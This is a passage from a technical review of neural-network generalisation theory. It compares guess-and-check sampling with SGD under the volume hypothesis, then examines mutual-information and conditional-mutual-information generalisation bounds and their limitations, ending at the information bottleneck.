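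Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) turned this reasoning into a theorem in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the true rule exactly. Guess and check needs about 1/p guesses at most, so it effectively chooses from a list of 1/p functions that someone drew up before seeing the data. Its error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples exceeds

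[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)]/ε

The probability p is relatively large if a much narrower network could also compute the rule, because many settings of the wide network copy the narrow one. Suppose a network has 20 inputs, 100 hidden units, one output and no biases, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If three hidden units are enough for the true rule, a copy needs the right 20 incoming weights for each of three units, the right outgoing weights for those three, and outgoing weights of zero for the other 97. The incoming weights of those 97 units can take any value. Only 160 of the 2,100 weights are therefore fixed, so p is at least 3^(−160). For an error below 10% with 95% probability, the theorem requires about 1,870 examples, while a bound that counts all 2,100 weights requires about 23,000.

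The search could take up to 10⁷⁶ guesses, so the theorem describes typical fits but doesn't give a practical way to find them. It also doesn't cover very small training sets. Since each spare unit adds one weight that must be zero, the number of examples the theorem requires grows slowly with width.

### The volume hypothesis

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tried guess and check on real images in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets contained 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The guessed networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD, even though a network of this size can fit all the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

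To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that weights that generalise well take up most of the region of weight space that fits the training data. SGD would then find good solutions mainly because there are so many of them, and its bias towards particular solutions would matter much less.

Chiang and colleagues also tested gradient-free methods that can handle larger training sets, including pattern search, which changes one weight at a time. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. This shows that training can work without gradients, but these methods still improve a network step by step, so it remains open whether training can work without such a search. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that these larger experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

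The similarity between SGD and guess and check depends on how one compares them. In a ReLU network without biases, making a layer's weights ten times larger makes the outputs ten times larger. This changes no predicted label, but it lowers the loss on examples the network already classifies correctly. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided each layer's weights by their norm before calculating the loss, and compared guessed and trained networks only within narrow ranges of this normalised loss. In their slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they note that SGD would do much better than guess and check without these ranges, because most guessed networks have a high normalised loss.

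A low normalised loss roughly means that the training examples lie far from the boundary between the classes, which is called having a large margin. Under both methods, networks with a lower normalised loss were more accurate. If SGD generalises better because it finds larger margins, comparing networks with equal loss removes that advantage.

### A starting range that stalls SGD

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) compared average accuracy without separating the networks by loss. It used 2,000 LeNets from each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens.

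| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check, weights between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The standard method, Kaiming initialisation, gives a unit smaller weights the more inputs it has, which keeps signals at a similar size from layer to layer. This scaling hardly affects guess and check, since rescaling a layer doesn't change the labels the network predicts.

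The original range stalled SGD because it made the network's outputs very large. If a network scores the right class higher than the other class by m, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to m has size 1/(1 + eᵐ). For m = 0.01, this is about 0.5. Making the weights of a five-layer network five times as large raises m for the same example to 0.01 × 5⁵, or about 31, and reduces the slope to about 3 × 10^(−14). Training therefore practically stops once every example is classified correctly, even if some are barely across the boundary.

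With standard starting weights, SGD keeps widening the margin after it has fitted the data. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already classified all the training images correctly. Training improved test accuracy in almost every case, and the final networks were about as accurate as those trained from ordinary random starts. So in this task SGD can improve a typical guessed fit, and its advantage does not depend on avoiding bad fits early on.

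The result at equal loss also differed with standard starting weights. After one epoch, the trained networks had normalised losses similar to those of guessed networks but were still more accurate at the same loss.

### Width and depth in small image networks

Peleg and Hein next varied network size. They used LeNets, fully connected networks and small ResNets on two-class tasks, with at most 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10. For each method and training-set size, they collected 100 networks that fitted the data, and repeated this with four different sets of images.

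Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD. As width increased, the accuracy of networks found by guess and check stayed about the same, and so did the probability that a random network fitted the data. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD.

Adding layers had the opposite effect. Guess and check became less accurate, and SGD became less accurate or stayed about the same. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the data by chance. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture, because guess and check uses no optimiser and still became less accurate. With enough data, though, deeper networks often generalise better. Peleg and Hein suspect this is true of guessed networks too, but testing it would take far too many guesses.

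Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check improves with width, which Peleg and Hein attribute to the normalisation. Dividing a layer's weights by their norm affects narrow and wide layers differently. For example, a layer that passes on 100 signals unchanged has 100 weights equal to 1 and a norm of 10, while a layer that does the same for 4 signals has a norm of 2, so the normalisation divides the wide layer's output by five times as much. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by the network's greatest measured sensitivity to its input, the accuracy of guessed networks at a given loss fell with width. Averaging accuracy over all the guessed networks avoids this problem.

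### Two theorems on matrix factorisation

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved what happens to guess and check in very wide and very deep versions of a simpler model. The model is a product of weight matrices,

W = W_d … W₂W₁

and it has to reproduce an unknown matrix W*. (They also consider versions with non-linear functions between the layers.) The training data are weighted sums of the entries of W*. The test is whether W also agrees with W* on sums that the training data leave undetermined. Continuous random weights almost never fit such data exactly, so guess and check accepts a guess once its training loss is below a chosen threshold.

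For example, suppose W* is a 2 × 2 matrix and the training data show that three of its entries are 1. If W* has rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of one another, the fourth entry must also be 1.

The first theorem keeps the depth fixed and lets the width of the hidden layers grow. The weights are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero and scaled so that the entries of W keep a finite size. In the limit of infinite width, a network accepted by guess and check is no more likely to predict the undetermined sums well than a random network drawn without checking it against the data.

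The proof uses the central limit theorem. In a two-layer linear model, each entry of W is a sum of one contribution from each hidden unit, so with many units the entries behave like independent draws from the same bell curve. The parts of W along perpendicular directions are then independent. The test involves only directions perpendicular to those in the training data, so fitting the data gives no information about the test. In the 2 × 2 example, the fourth entry is a random number centred on zero, whatever the other three are.

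Gradient descent avoids this problem if the weights start small enough, because it builds a low-rank solution one component at a time. Alexander and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent.

The second theorem keeps the width fixed and adds layers. It covers linear models whose true matrix W* has rank one. The training sums must also satisfy the restricted isometry property, which means they approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. As the depth grows, the probability that an accepted guess generalises well approaches 1.

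The reason is that a product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one. Each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the differences multiply. For 2 × 2 matrices with independent entries from a bell curve, the ratio between the larger and the smaller singular value typically doubles with each layer, so after 20 layers it is about a million. Since W* has rank one and W nearly does, their difference has a rank of nearly two at most. The restricted isometry property then gives, approximately,

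c‖W − W*‖² ≤ Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, W − W*⟩²

for some positive constant c, where ⟨Aᵢ, W⟩ is the i-th training sum. The right-hand side is small when W fits the data, so W must be close to W*. In the 2 × 2 example, a very deep model that fits the three known entries almost always predicts about 1 for the fourth.

If the fourth entry were really 3, W* would have rank two, but the same deep model would still predict about 1. Depth helps in the theorem because the random product is close to rank one and the true matrix has rank one.

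Peleg and Hein's image networks followed neither pattern. Width did not affect guess and check, and depth made it worse. One difference is that in the wide limit of the matrix model, the entries of W are uncorrelated. A very wide image network gives correlated outputs for similar images, so a training label still provides information about other images. The infinitely wide network of the previous section generalised well on MNIST for this reason. Alexander and colleagues' width theorem keeps the data fixed, so it is also consistent with the guarantee by Buzaglo and colleagues, which requires more examples as the network widens.

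### Estimating volumes on larger training sets

Guess and check can't be used with hundreds of examples, but methods from statistical physics can estimate how much of the weight space gives each combination of training and test performance. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) did this for a small network that classified points on spirals. Among the networks with no training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better.

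In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026) applied a related method to four tasks. They used algorithms designed for simulating molecules, treating the weights as particle positions. Typical networks with a low training loss generally generalised better than networks trained with SGD. Among networks with a low training loss, those that generalised occupied more of the weight space than those that did not.

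These results go further than the volume hypothesis, which doesn't require randomly drawn networks that fit the data to generalise better than networks trained with SGD. But the random networks' advantage was smaller in wider networks, and in one task it disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggested in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that Peleg and Hein reached the opposite conclusion because they used at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues used larger training sets. Pakman and colleagues therefore studied networks trained on 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

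Each weight in their networks was either −1 or +1. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, so there were 2^75,958 possible settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. Pakman and colleagues estimated g with Wang–Landau sampling, which works as follows:

1. Start from any setting of the weights, with an estimate of g = 1 for every combination of A and Q.
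2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new A and Q.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g_old/g_new), where g_old and g_new are the current estimates for the old and new combinations. Otherwise, keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate for the combination where the search now is by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.718, and record the visit.
5. When the search has visited all combinations about equally often, clear the record of visits, replace f with √f and continue. Stop when f is very close to 1.

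The third step makes the search favour combinations that seem rare, and the fourth makes it less likely to return to a combination each time it visits. If the estimates were fixed, the search would spend time at each combination in proportion to its true number of settings divided by its estimated number. So if every combination receives equal time, the estimates must be proportional to the true numbers. Suppose 999 settings have one accuracy and a single setting has another. Random draws would find the single setting once in a thousand tries, but with estimates in the ratio 999 to 1, the search would spend half its time there.

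To make the calculation feasible, Pakman and colleagues considered only settings with at most five training errors and limited the test accuracy to a range around the most common values. They ran several searches on overlapping parts of this range and exchanged settings between them. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

The number of settings fell steeply on both sides of the most common test accuracy, so guess and check would almost certainly end near that value. Pakman and colleagues compared it with the accuracy of networks trained by BinaryConnect, a method that stores a real number for each weight but uses only its sign to calculate the output. Adam updated the stored numbers, using either all the examples or a mini-batch at each step. For the smallest network on MNIST, the test accuracies were:

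| Training images | Typical random fit | Gradient training, all examples | Gradient training, mini-batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The accuracy gap between random fits and training on all the examples narrowed from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5, but some narrowing is inevitable as both accuracies approach 100%. The random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained networks with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so they fell further behind by this measure. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The evidence that random fits are catching up therefore depends on the data set and the measure.

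The gap also did not always shrink with more data. For a deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points with 30 images to 8.3 with 300, then rose to 12.6 with 600. Accuracy varied considerably between training runs, so small changes in the gap mean little. In every comparison, though, the trained networks were more accurate on average than the typical randomly drawn network that fit the data.

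The range of test accuracies among random fits narrowed as the training set grew. The example with good and bad functions shows how this can happen without closing the gap between random and trained networks. Suppose that, besides the one network in a million with an error rate of 5%, one in 10¹² has an error rate of 1%. With 32 training examples, guess and check almost always finds a network with 5% error. Among the networks that fit the data, those with 1% error outnumber those with 5% error only after about 335 examples. An optimiser that favours the better networks can find them with fewer examples, so it can still generalise better than guess and check even where most fits already generalise fairly well.

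*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) offers a similar explanation for why training on a small data set does not find the better solutions found with a large one. On the small data set, those solutions occupy less volume than the ones training finds.

Training set size may not be the only reason for the conflict, since the advantage Yang and colleagues found also depended on the width of the network. Pakman and colleagues caution that networks with binary weights differ from ordinary ones. None of their results shows whether the gap would close with a full training set of tens of thousands of images.

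### Which causes the comparison can separate

If trained networks are more accurate than guessed ones with the same architecture, data and distribution of random weights, then the volume of good fits cannot explain all of the trained networks' accuracy. Something about the training procedure must contribute, but it need not be the update rule. Guess and check accepts any network without training errors, while SGD with cross-entropy loss continues to widen the margin after the training errors are gone. A version of guess and check that also required a low normalised loss would produce more accurate networks too. Part of SGD's advantage may therefore come from the loss and the stopping rule, and other ways of minimising the same loss might have that advantage too.

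Two methods can reach equal accuracy even if the optimiser has an effect. In the experiment with 16 images, SGD and guess-and-check differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point only because the starting weights had stalled SGD. Methods with the same average accuracy can also learn different functions, so comparing their averages gives little information about the rest of the learned distribution.

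Volume depends on how one writes down the model. Suppose a coefficient β lies between 0 and 1. If β is a weight drawn uniformly from that range, it has a 1% chance of being below 0.01. If the network instead computes β = u², with u drawn uniformly from the same range, the chance is 10%. Both models can express the same functions, but guess and check favours small coefficients more strongly in the second. What Peleg and Hein call the bias of the architecture therefore includes how the weights enter the model and the distribution they are drawn from.

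This also complicates their conclusion about width. Guess and check did not improve in wider networks, so SGD's improvement can't be explained by a larger share of the networks that fit the data generalising well. But SGD improved only when the architecture changed, so the benefit depends on both SGD and width. When both methods get worse with depth, a shared architectural cause is plausible, though the reasons could also differ.

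Even if randomly drawn networks generalised exactly as well as trained ones, that would not explain why good fits, meaning those that generalise well, are common. Pakman and colleagues argue that the large volume of good fits results from the architecture's bias towards simple functions and is not a separate explanation. Whether a fit is good also depends on the labels of data outside the training set. If the labels of all the test images of zeros and sevens were reversed, the same randomly drawn networks would still fit the same 16 training images, but their average test accuracy would be 17.2% instead of 82.8%.

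## Can mutual information between data and weights explain how well a trained network generalises?

Comparing trained networks with random ones that fit the same data can show that the training procedure matters. It doesn't show which property of the procedure keeps the error on new data low. One candidate is how little the final weights depend on the particular training examples. If another sample from the same source would have led to much the same weights, the network should do about as well on new examples as on the ones it trained on. The mutual information I(W; S) between the final weights W and the training data S measures this dependence. (It is a different quantity from the information in a layer's activations or about the random seed.)

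### From dependence to a bound

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that

|expected generalisation gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(W; S)/n)

Here n is the number of training examples, the information is in nats, and the expectation is over training sets and seeds. For any fixed weights, the distribution of the loss across examples must have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a loss between 0 and 1, σ = ½ is always enough. With 1,000 examples and 20 nats, the bound is √(2 × 0.25 × 20/1,000) = 0.1. If the training error averages 3%, the error on new data averages at most 13%. A choice among e²⁰ (about 485 million) functions can carry at most 20 nats of information.

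The proof compares the trained weights with weights from an unrelated training set. The examples in S are new to the unrelated weights, so their average loss on S is, in expectation, their loss on new data. The gap Δ is therefore the difference in expected loss on S between unrelated weights and the weights trained on S. I(W; S) measures how far apart these two situations are as probability distributions. A standard inequality for that distance gives, for every number λ,

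I(W; S) ≥ λΔ − λ²σ²/2n

The last term contains σ²/n because averaging n independent losses reduces their variance by a factor of n. The right-hand side is largest at λ = nΔ/σ², where it equals nΔ²/2σ². Solving for Δ gives the bound. In *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) make the same comparison with other measures of distance to bound the probability of a large gap instead of its average.

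### Why the algorithm enters

A capacity bound depends on the model class, so the Inception network that fitted random labels has the same capacity however it is trained. I(W; S) also depends on the training procedure and the source of the data. A procedure that ignores the data has I(W; S) = 0 and an expected gap of zero, even if its model class could fit any labels. Its error may still be 50%, because the bound limits only the gap.

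Xu and Raginsky also looked for the procedure that best balances training loss against information, by minimising the training loss plus 1/β times an upper bound on I(W; S). The minimiser is the Gibbs algorithm, which draws weights with probability proportional to their prior probability times exp(−β × training loss). If the loss counts errors and β grows without limit, this distribution becomes the Bayesian posterior that guess and check samples from.

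For that posterior, the information is at most the average of ln(1/P(S)), where P(S) is the probability that random weights produce all the training labels. In the earlier MNIST example with 10,000 images, P(S) was about 2^(−2,000). If that value is typical, the information is at most about 1,390 nats and the gap is at most 0.26. The theorem that Valle Pérez and colleagues used gave a bound of 13.4% from the same P(S), because it uses the fact that the training error is zero.

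### When the information is infinite

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that if the weights are a deterministic function of the training set and both are continuous, the mutual information between them is infinite and the bound is useless. Random starting weights do not always fix this. In the two-weight model, training on the input (2, 1) with answer 2 ends exactly on the line 2a + b = 2 whatever the starting weights. If the data vary continuously, weights trained on an unrelated example have zero probability of landing on that line, so the mutual information is still infinite.

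A computer stores data and weights with finitely many digits, so the mutual information I(W; S) is finite, but not necessarily small. If every training set leads to different weights, I(W; S) equals the entropy of the whole training set. For 1,000 independent images with 100 nats of entropy each, that is 100,000 nats. The bound on the generalisation gap is then about 7, although the gap can't exceed 1.

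A learner can generalise very well even when the mutual information between its training data and its weights is infinite. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is 0 below some unknown threshold and 1 above it. The learner has a single weight, its estimate of the threshold, which it sets to the largest training input with label 0. It makes no training errors, and on new inputs it errs only between its estimate and the true threshold. With 1,000 examples, its expected error is at most 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. But the mutual information is infinite, because the weight is an exact copy of a training input that can take any value between 0 and 1.

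Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, identify this as the basic problem with I(W; S). Exposing one data point does not harm generalisation, but a single continuous data point contains infinite information. Larger model classes, including neural networks, can also contain such threshold functions.

### Single examples and added noise

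One repair measures the information about each example separately. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, replaced the bound with

(1/n) Σᵢ √(2σ² I(W; Zᵢ))

where Zᵢ is the i-th example. Suppose the learner stores the average of 1,000 numbers from a bell curve. The average contains infinite information about all the numbers together, but only about 0.0005 nats about any one of them, because the other 999 hide it. For any loss between 0 and 1, the bound is then about 0.016.

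This doesn't help with the threshold learner, because its weight has a positive probability of exactly equalling the i-th input. That probability would be zero if the two were independent, so the mutual information between the weight and even a single example is infinite.

Another repair adds random noise to the weights. For the threshold learner with 1,000 examples, the learned threshold varies by about 0.001 between training sets. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 reduces the information to at most 0.05 nats, which limits the noisy learner's gap to about 0.5%. The noise changes the training error and the error on new data by up to about 0.25 percentage points each on average. Adding both changes to the 0.5% limits the original learner's gap to about 1%. More noise lowers the information but changes the errors more.

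For neural networks, researchers often analyse stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a version of SGD that adds noise at every step. They add up how much information each step can contribute, given the noise and how much the gradient varies between examples. The result applies to SGLD and depends heavily on the amount of noise.

### One coin flip per example

Steinke and Zakynthinou instead changed what the information is about. Imagine drawing 2n examples and arranging them in n pairs. A fair coin decides which example of each pair goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that the weights give about the coin flips U to someone who already knows all 2n examples:

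CMI = I(W; U | all 2n examples)

Each flip has an entropy of one bit, or ln 2 nats, so the CMI is at most n ln 2. Exposing one training example now adds at most one bit to the CMI, however many digits the example has. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most √(2 CMI/n). If the training error is zero, the expected error on new data is also at most 3 CMI/n.

The coin puts the example just below the true threshold, out of the 2,000, in the training set with probability ½, and the threshold learner then stores it. The learner stores the second nearest with probability ¼, the third with probability ⅛, and so on. This distribution has an entropy of 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, so the general bound on the gap is 5.3% and the bound for zero training error is 0.42%.

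When a neural network with continuous weights is trained deterministically, the CMI is finite but too large to give a useful bound. Almost every choice of n examples leads to slightly different weights, so someone who knew all 2n examples could in principle try every choice and find the one that produces these exact weights. The CMI is then n ln 2, and the general bound is √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, but the gap can't exceed 1 anyway.

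### Information in predictions

Weights can store details that hardly affect what the network does. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, therefore replaced the weights with the network's predictions. In their simplest version, Fᵢ is the network's two predictions on the i-th pair, and Uᵢ is that pair's coin flip. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most the average over pairs of

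√(2 I(Fᵢ; Uᵢ))

The information is calculated for fixed pairs and then averaged over draws of the pairs. Since the weights determine the predictions, the predictions can't contain more information about the flip than the weights do. In a two-class task, Fᵢ has only four possible values.

For the threshold learner, only pairs with an example just below the true threshold contribute much. The learner gets the nearest such example right only if it trained on it, so its prediction on that example reveals the coin flip. Predictions on more distant examples reveal progressively less. Without any noise, adding up the contributions gives a bound of about 0.33%, roughly three times the true gap.

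Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the bound on networks that distinguish handwritten fours from nines. They trained a four-layer convolutional network with about 200,000 weights on 75 to 4,000 examples, and fixed the seed to make training deterministic. For each training-set size, they drew five sets of pairs and trained on 30 random choices from each set. The bound followed the gap closely and was already informative with 75 examples. A network four times as wide, with about 3 million weights, gave nearly the same results, and its gap was about 1% with 4,000 examples.

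For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The bound was about three times the gap. With 20,000 examples, the gap was 5% and the bound was 16%. They also trained this network with SGLD to compare the new, prediction-based bound with an earlier one based on information in the weights. After one epoch, the gap was about 0.02, the prediction-based bound 0.1 and the weight-based bound 0.45. But when they trained the digit network with SGLD, the weight-based bound was tighter for the first 12 epochs.

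These experiments show that the information in a network's predictions can be small even when the information in its weights is infinite. But the bound has little practical advantage for measuring generalisation, because to calculate it the researchers needed each network's predictions on examples it had not trained on, and those predictions already give an estimate of the generalisation gap.

### Convex problems where the bounds stay large

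Researchers can test the bounds against a proven result when the loss is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the weights. If the slope of the loss is at most L and the weights stay within a distance R of the origin, gradient descent on n training examples, with a suitable step size and number of steps, has a generalisation gap of at most the order of LR/√n, however many weights there are. This result follows from stability, which means that replacing one training example changes the final weights only slightly.

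*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) constructs convex problems in which the generalisation gap shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, but the information bounds do not shrink. Each example is a random string of 1.5n²2ⁿ zeros and ones. The proof requires a large n, but n = 10 illustrates the idea. Each string then has 153,600 positions, and about 150 of them are zero in all ten training examples.

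The loss contains a term that pushes the weights at these 150 positions away from zero by one small step, about 0.014. The other weights stay much closer to zero, so anyone who sees the weights can pick out the 150 positions and check which example in each pair is zero at all of them. The training example always passes this check, and the other example passes with probability only 2^(−150). The check therefore almost always identifies the training example, and the CMI grows in proportion to n.

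Adding noise doesn't solve the problem. To hide steps of 0.014, the noise has to be about that large at each of the 153,600 positions. This would move the weights by about 5.5 in total, but the allowed region has a radius of only 1. Noise small enough to leave the loss nearly unchanged would leave the steps visible. Haghifam and colleagues proved that no amount of noise makes the bound shrink with n, even if the amount is chosen with full knowledge of the problem. Single-example bounds and a version based on information in the losses also fail.

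Their result concerns gradient descent on a carefully designed loss, but Livni (2024) showed in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* that the difficulty extends to every accurate algorithm and to a very simple loss. Each example z is a list of d numbers, all either 1/√d or −1/√d, and the loss is the squared distance ‖w − z‖². The best w is the mean of the distribution. For any algorithm that reliably comes close to the best loss, there is a distribution for which I(W; S) grows at least in proportion to d if the sample size and accuracy stay fixed.

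A learner that simply averages its training examples illustrates the problem. With 1,000 examples and equally likely signs, one can calculate the bounds directly:

| Coordinates d | I(W; S) in nats | Bound from the whole training set | Bound from single examples | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 4,180 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.2 million | 183 | 63 | 0.002 |

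The bounds in the table use the full range of the loss, from 0 to 4. The loss varies much less on these examples, so a bound that took this into account would be smaller. But adding one large coordinate that is usually positive would make the loss vary widely again.

The CMI is also close to its maximum when d is a million. The dot product of the learned average with a training example is about 0.001, because the example makes up a thousandth of the average. With a new example, it is around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.00003, so the dot product identifies the training examples almost perfectly. The true gap is still only 0.002, because it depends on how much an example's trace in the average changes the loss, whereas CMI depends on whether that trace is detectable.

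*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proves that accurate algorithms can't avoid this in general. Every algorithm whose loss is reliably within ε of the best possible has a CMI of at least order 1/ε² on some problem of this kind, for some data distribution. The best algorithms need only about 1/ε² examples to reach that accuracy, so their CMI is then proportional to n and the bound stays constant while ε shrinks. If the loss also curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction, the CMI and the number of examples needed are both of order 1/ε, and the bound fails in the same way.

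An algorithm can reduce its CMI by using less of the data. If it trains on only 100 of 10,000 available examples, the CMI is at most 69 nats and, for a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.12. But its accuracy is then what one would expect from training on 100 examples.

### What projection and rounding restore

The weights in these examples contain a lot of information that has little effect on the loss, so one response is to discard it before measuring the mutual information. *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility* (2023) did this for the problem of Haghifam and colleagues and obtained a bound that shrinks as 1/n. Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi extended the approach to CMI and to the problems of Livni and of Attias and colleagues in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025).

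A simplified version of their method draws a list θ of random signs, independently of the data, and keeps only the dot product of θ with the weights w, rounded to one of 1,000 values. It then replaces w with θ multiplied by this number. On average over θ, the new weights equal w, apart from the rounding, so the average gap is almost unchanged if the loss is linear in the weights. But the rounded number contains at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of information about the coin flips, even if w has a million coordinates.

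The full bound adds the small change in the gap to the term with the reduced information. For a linear loss, Sefidgaran and colleagues prove that the gap is at most 8LR/√n for any data distribution and any number of weights. The same bound holds for the squared distance, because the other terms in the squared distance don't affect the gap. For the averaging learner with 1,000 examples, this bound is 0.51 in every row of the table.

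This restores a bound that shrinks with n, but it is the same for every learning algorithm. A capacity bound does as well on these problems, since standard capacity arguments, as Livni notes, already give a rate of 1/√n for the squared distance. With 1,000 examples, a direct calculation gives about 0.06. Sefidgaran and colleagues also cover a wider class of problems that need not be convex, where their bound shrinks more slowly, as 1/n^(1/4).

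They also show that, for the linear loss, any algorithm has a compressed version with nearly the same gap, but its weights don't let anyone reliably identify a substantial share of the training examples. This is consistent with the result of Attias and colleagues, because their theorem assumes that the weights stay within a bounded region, and the compressed weights can lie far outside it.

### A data source with two points

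Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, give an example in which the bounds are loose even though the data are very simple. There are only two possible inputs, at right angles to each other, each with a fixed answer and probability ½. A linear model that has fitted both makes no errors, so a generalisation gap remains only if all n training examples are the same point, which has probability 2^(1−n). The model may then be wrong on the other point, which makes up half of new data, so the expected gap is of the order of 2^(−n).

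Yang and Chaudhari compare this with published bounds. Those based on the norm of the weights shrink as 1/√n, and those that add up information along a noisy training path shrink as 1/n. With n = 20 examples, 1/n is 0.05 and 2^(−n) is about one in a million.

The exact information can be much smaller than these methods suggest, but a small change in training can greatly increase it. Suppose each example is one of two points, and a linear model starts from zero and trains until it fits the data exactly. The final weights then depend only on which points appeared, not on how often. With 20 examples, I(W; S) is about 0.00003 nats, and the Xu–Raginsky bound is 0.0008 for a loss between 0 and 1. If training stops slightly earlier, the last digits of the weights also depend on how many times each point appeared. The information then rises to about 2.2 nats and the bound to 0.24, although the predictions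 hardly change.

Yang and Chaudhari compare training on all n examples with training on all but one, instead of measuring information. They track how much the two runs differ in their loss on the omitted example. The n − 1 shared examples pull the runs together, while another influence pushes them apart. An equation that combines the two influences gives the correct rate of 2^(−n) in this case.

### Estimating information from repeated runs

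Mutual information is difficult to estimate even where it is small enough to be useful. Suppose someone trains 1,000 networks, each on a new training set, and records the 1,000 pairs of data and weights. A fake procedure could pick each pair at random from a fixed list of 100 million pairs produced by real training. The chance that any pair appears twice in 1,000 picks is only about 0.5%, so the results would look just like real training. But the information between data and weights in the fake procedure is at most ln 10⁸, or 18.4 nats, even if it is much larger in real training.

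Therefore, no method that works for every distribution can reliably establish from 1,000 runs that the information exceeds 18.4 nats, even if the true value is a million nats. This limit grows with the logarithm of the number of runs, so a million runs would raise it only to about 32 nats.

Bounding the gap requires an upper limit on the mutual information I(W; S), which samples alone can't provide when the data and weights are continuous. If one seed in a million made the procedure copy a training input exactly into a weight, I(W; S) would be infinite, but a thousand runs would almost certainly not include such a seed. Upper limits therefore have to come from a mathematical analysis of the training procedure.

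Prediction-based bounds are easier to estimate because each prediction has only a few possible values. Harutyunyan and colleagues counted how often each combination of predictions and coin flip occurred. With k runs, this estimate has a systematic error of order 1/k. Even a small error can matter, because the bound takes a square root. If all four combinations of predictions are equally likely and unrelated to the coin flip, 30 runs give an average estimate of about 0.05 nats instead of zero. That could raise the bound for that pair by as much as 0.3. A pair on which the network always makes the same predictions adds nothing, so the problem is smaller on easy tasks.

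### Comparing two training procedures

Suppose procedures A and B both fit their training data perfectly. With procedure A, the network has a 5% chance of misclassifying each image outside the training set, and the mistakes fall on different images in each run. With procedure B, 16% of the pairs contain one difficult image, which the network misclassifies unless that image was in its training set. The network classifies all other images correctly.

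| | Procedure A | Procedure B |
|---|---|---|
| True generalisation gap | 5% | 8% |
| Prediction-based bound | 26% | 19% |

Procedure A generalises better than B, but its bound is higher. With A, a mistake reveals the coin flip, but mistakes are rare on every pair. With B, the predictions always reveal the flip on 16% of the pairs and never on the rest. A's bound is higher because the square root gives many small amounts of information more weight than a few large ones.

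Both bounds are correct, and the calculation involves no estimation error. The ranking is wrong because the bounds are loose by different amounts. Concluding from bounds alone that A generalises better than B requires an upper bound on A's gap that is smaller than a lower bound on B's.

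## Does mutual information between a network's layers and its inputs track generalisation?

The I(W; S) bounds use the information that the weights contain about the training data. Another line of research treats the weights as fixed and studies the information that a layer's activations, the outputs of its units, contain about the input. Let X be a randomly chosen input, Y its correct label and T the activations of one layer. Then I(X; T) is the information the layer contains about the input, and I(T; Y) is the information it contains about the label.

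In 1999, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, a method for compressing X into a summary T that still predicts Y. It minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where β sets how much the prediction matters relative to the compression. A good summary of a cat photograph, for example, would keep the features that identify a cat and drop the background.

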